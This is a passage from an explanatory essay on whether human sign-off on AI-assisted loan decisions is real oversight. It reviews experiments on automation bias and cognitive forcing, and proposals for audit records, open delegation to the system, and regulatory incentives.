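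An American applicant could sue if the bank's letter gave the wrong reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would let him recover his actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual case. But he would be suing over the inaccurate letter, and would still have to connect it to any loss he claimed.

The bank would therefore do most of the explaining, and probably nobody would be penalized. The officer is the easiest person to discipline, because her name is on the file and her manager can reprimand her without a regulator's permission. To discipline anyone on the product team, the bank would first have to trace the refusal to the instruction about falls in income, and a complaint about one loan gives it little reason to investigate that far.

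## What would bring approval and actual decision-making together?

The bank's file credits the officer with a decision that came largely from the memo. The bank could correct this by changing her work so that she actually makes the decision, or by changing the record to show what the system decided and who allowed it to. Researchers have tested the first approach in many experiments, though most were short and artificial. The second is supported mainly by argument.

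### Deciding before seeing the advice

If the officer had to write "lend" or "decline" before seeing the memo, her first impression could no longer come from it. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, which also includes delaying the advice or giving it only on request. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three forcing designs with two ordinary displays of AI explanations in an experiment with 199 people. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with forcing, but they also accepted fewer correct ones, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). People who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others, so the average could look good even if some officers barely improved.

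A newer experiment looks more encouraging. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two brain teasers with five possible answers each. People without help got 33 per cent right, those who could consult ChatGPT straight away got 49 per cent, and those who were first invited to answer alone got 67 per cent. But the last group's unaided answers were only 38 per cent right. Their improvement came when they turned to ChatGPT, which they consulted about twice as often as the group with immediate access. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so consulting it more could only help. Answering alone first may have usefully shown people that they needed advice, but the experiment can't show whether they would have resisted a bad memo.

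Where the advice can be wrong, the results are weaker. Deciding first did not help in the heart-sound trial. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

Whether doctors answered before or after seeing the AI's analysis also made little overall difference when 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), used a customised version of GPT-4 that analysed each case and then listed where it and the doctor disagreed. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent and those who answered first scored 82, a difference that could be due to chance. But the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points.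 Answering first took about a minute longer per case, which could also be due to chance.

This trial exposed a flaw in the remedy. Doctors who answered first gave their views to the system, and the AI's list then contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of those cases, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. The doctors' views seem to have influenced the AI's list. A bank that wants two independent opinions should therefore hide the officer's view from the memo writer until the memo is finished.

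The officer should also record how sure she is of her first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 27 people whose first answers differed from the AI's. They adopted the AI's answer 82 per cent of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36 per cent of the time when they were most confident. At the bank, a switch from a confident "lend" to a refusal would deserve a second look.

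### The best case for each side

The language model could write one case for lending and another for declining, so that the officer reads both "irregular" and "recovering". In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried this with 192 people, using hard two-option questions. The AI answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly. Half the participants read the AI's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. This improved their accuracy where the AI was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

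Averages can easily hide such a gain. If an AI is right three times in four, a three-point gain in people's accuracy where it is wrong is cancelled out by a one-point loss where it is right. A bank might accept that trade, since it employs the officer to catch the errors. But the questions in this trial had right answers, so the trial can't show whether two memos would put the officer back in control of a judgement call like the ones in the coin-flip trial.

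The two cases would also have to be equally well argued. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, largely because they followed more of the wrong ones, and people did not become more accurate. The most persuasive version also made them much slower.

### Reasons for agreeing

The bank asks for a justification only when the officer disagrees. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested requiring one for every choice, in a randomised trial with 129 students. Each student wrote a proposal for a data analysis and received eight AI suggestions, four of them deliberately flawed. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion adopted 65 per cent of the flawed ones. Those who also had to justify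 each choice adopted 41 per cent, or about one fewer bad suggestion each. They did not reject more of the sound suggestions, accepting 86 per cent of them, compared with 81 per cent in the other group.

However, many of the justifications were superficial, and two in five flawed suggestions were still accepted. Many of the analysts Herdağdelen and colleagues studied repeated the agent's arguments, and the officer could likewise copy her reason from the memo.

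A more specific question may work better. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking them to find the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to their mental load. Participants thought it more helpful to consider what would happen if a step changed, but that question worked less well. Asking both seemed ineffective or even harmful. So the officer's preferences may be a poor guide to which safeguards the bank should keep.

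An officer asked to identify the assumptions in a memo might notice the assumption that two poor years predict the next one. Spending one minute on this question for each of 80 files would take 80 minutes of her day, whereas writing a full ten-minute justification for each would take more than 13 hours.

### More time and fewer approvals

None of these steps helps much if the officer has only six minutes, but extra time doesn't guarantee a better check. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The officer should spend any extra time on evidence that doesn't come from the memo, especially the bank statements.

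The bank can also make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, totaling 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. If the memo linked each figure to a line in the bank statements, the officer could verify it in seconds. But the links would not lead her to the new contract, because the memo leaves it out.

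Authority to disagree is harder to test in an experiment. The EDPS notes that staff may accept a recommendation because they fear the consequences of overriding one that turns out to be right. A bank that wants loan officers to override the system when they disagree therefore has to protect an officer who reasonably approves a loan the system rejected, even if the borrower defaults.

Putting every safeguard on every file could backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. It may be better to ask for fewer, more meaningful approvals. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, lets users review, edit and approve an agent's whole plan instead of each action, and they can still interrupt the agent later. The bank's officer could approve a plan for collecting documents in the same way. But if she misses a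 fault in the plan, the agent repeats it on every file.

### When human control makes decisions worse

An officer who actually makes the decision, instead of only approving the AI's, may decide badly. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. They did worse when making decisions but better when creating content. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, but if the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse. Recchia and colleagues point out that the overall loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

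Most of those experiments involved older kinds of AI. Epocrates, a medical information service, cites a later study in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while doctors using it scored 76. Everett and colleagues reused that study's cases to test a structured system. Doctors using it scored 82 to 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for doctors without AI and an average of 87 for the AI alone. The gap between doctors using the system and the AI alone was no longer statistically significant, although a trial of this size could miss a modest difference. Better design seems to have prevented most of the drop in scores from involving a doctor, but the doctors did not measurably improve on the AI.

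In the same trial, doctors who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's analysis then improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. Doctors may be less able to improve on later models' answers. Epocrates reports that OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, against 15.9 per cent for physicians on a subset of them.

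Suppose again that the lending system misjudges 10 applicants in 100 and the officer, working alone, misjudges 20. A reform that had her make every decision herself would double the bank's mistakes. Her control is justified only if she has information the system lacks, or if the bank has a reason other than accuracy.

### Should the organisation have to prove that oversight works?

In a 2022 paper on government algorithms that Wilson and colleagues quote, Ben Green argues that policies on human oversight rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the policies do harm by reassuring people about systems they might otherwise have rejected and by letting agencies blame the overseers when those systems fail.

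Green therefore wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. It could go ahead only after democratic review and approval of this justification and evidence. For example, a benefits office might have to test its case handlers with planted errors before launch and publish how many they caught.

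This would take time, and the delay could also harm people. If officials misjudge 20 claims in 100 and the new system would misjudge 10, officials make ten avoidable mistakes in every 100 claims they decide in the meantime. Green could reply that the office doesn't know either error rate until it runs the tests.

Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes fail. His 2023 proposal, which the EDPS summarises, applies institutionalised distrust, the idea from democratic theory that institutions earn trust by planning for error and self-interest. Organisations would justify their systems in detailed reports, rotate overseers or limit their terms, and involve several people in supervision. They would also define each overseer's powers narrowly, let people challenge them in court, and disclose whether the oversight is real or symbolic, including test results.

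At the bank, an officer from another branch might review a sample of refusals for six months and then hand over to someone else. Rotation makes her less likely to adopt the lending team's habits, but it also removes her just as she learns how the memos go wrong. The EDPS notes that involving more people does not guarantee more competence.

Defenders of human decisions reply that people supply context and legitimacy. Recchia and colleagues found some support for the claim about context when they reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment, where people probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't. The researchers expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. It may last longer for private facts than for general knowledge, since even a very capable model can't know about a contract nobody has given it. But an officer who reads only the memo would have to call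 the applicant or read his papers to gain this advantage.

Legitimacy is separate from accuracy. An applicant may reasonably want to put his case to a person who can change the outcome, even if that person makes slightly more mistakes. A nominal reviewer can't change it. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, warn that an overseer without training, competence or authority could be worse than none, because she creates a false sense of legitimacy.

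### Changing the record instead

If officers add little to a type of decision, the bank could stop presenting it as theirs. The smallest step is to log what the system contributed, including the version of the language model, its instructions, the papers it used and the first draft of the memo. The log should also show what the officer opened and in what order. Staff may object to such close monitoring, and others could use the log as evidence against the bank.

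Anthropic has tried to measure who makes the decisions in coding sessions, using a classifier that lists the meaningful decisions and attributes each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the work. These figures need careful interpretation because the person who states a choice may not be the one who determined it. In the coin-flip trial, for example, the analysts made their choices openly after the agent had argued for one option.

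The bank's board could go further and openly delegate authority to the system. Its resolution could name the head of lending as the system's owner and set an error rate at which that authority lapses. Open delegation risks making a poor system official, so the board should pass the resolution only if it has the kind of evidence Green wants.

The bank could also treat the decision as automated and give every refused applicant the right to contest it. Reviewers would then spend their time on people who believe the system is wrong and may have evidence of it. But some people with good cases will not object. The bank would have to review a sample of unchallenged refusals to find their cases, and the EDPS points out that this kind of review may find the harm only after it has happened.

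### What current rules reward

Existing rules give some support to an officer who really decides. Recording her view first and shortening her queue would help the bank meet the AI Act's rules on overseers and, in the United States, write accurate refusal letters. The same steps would help businesses that have to pass California's test of human involvement. But none of these rules requires the person reviewing a decision to give reasons for agreeing.

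Being open about delegating decisions to software often puts an organisation at a legal disadvantage. A bank that admits its system makes the decisions needs an exception to the EU's ban on such decisions and takes on extra duties in the UK. A bank with a nominal human reviewer can at least argue that neither the ban nor the duties apply. A public authority may not even have the power to delegate decisions to software.

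The SCHUFA ruling and the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive weaken this incentive to pretend, because a lender can't avoid either just by adding a signature. There is less support for a better record, since the OCC's framework only suggests a named owner for each use of AI, and the AI Act's logging rules don't clearly cover what the officer read.

### Two versions of the loan process

Suppose the bank handles 800 applications a day with ten officers. If officers are to actually decide every loan, they need about half an hour per file. In that time, the officer reads the bank statements, records her view and how confident she is, reads the strongest argument for each side, notes what those arguments assume, and signs. At 16 files a day per officer, the bank needs 50 officers instead of ten.

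If an officer costs €60,000 a year, the 40 extra officers cost €2.4 million, or about €14 per application over 220 working days. The self-employed man lost about €1,370 because he was refused, so the change would have to prevent about 1,750 similar losses a year, or one for every 100 applications, to cover its cost. The bank would pay, but applicants would get most of the benefit. There might be no benefit if the officers judged worse than the system.

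Under open delegation, the system decides and the bank keeps ten officers. If the system refuses 30 per cent of applicants, 240 people a day get a letter stating that an automated system refused them, giving its reasons and inviting further evidence. At half an hour each, ten officers could review 160 refusals a day. If half the refused applicants objected, the officers could review all 120 objections and 40 unchallenged refusals chosen at random. The self-employed man's letter would give "irregular income" as the reason, and he could send his contract in response, but he would have to know that it mattered.

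The bank could also combine the two by openly automating approvals and having officers decide the 240 likely refusals, which would take 15 officers. But an officer would then know that the system recommends refusing any file she receives. If the bank mixed in 80 files that the system would approve, one file in four would be a likely approval, and the bank would need 20 officers.

| What an auditor wants to verify | Bank's present process | Officer decides every loan | System decides openly |
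|---|---|---|---|
| Who settled the refusal | Only who signed it | Whether the officer's view changed after she saw the memos | The system, under the board's resolution |
| Whether anyone read the evidence | No | Which pages she opened and for how long | Only for contested or sampled refusals |
| What the system contributed | The final memo | Both memos, and when she saw them | Score, memo, instructions and model version |
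| Who answers for faulty instructions | Unclear | Whoever the bank names as owner | The head of lending |
| Whether review corrects errors | Not from the override rate | Results on planted errors | Objections upheld and errors found in the sample |

An auditor would still have to trust some records without being able to check them. An officer who must record her view first could ask the chatbot on her phone and enter its answer as her own independent judgement. Open delegation removes that problem for most loans, because nobody claims that an officer judged them, but the problem could return whenever an applicant objects and an officer reviews his case.
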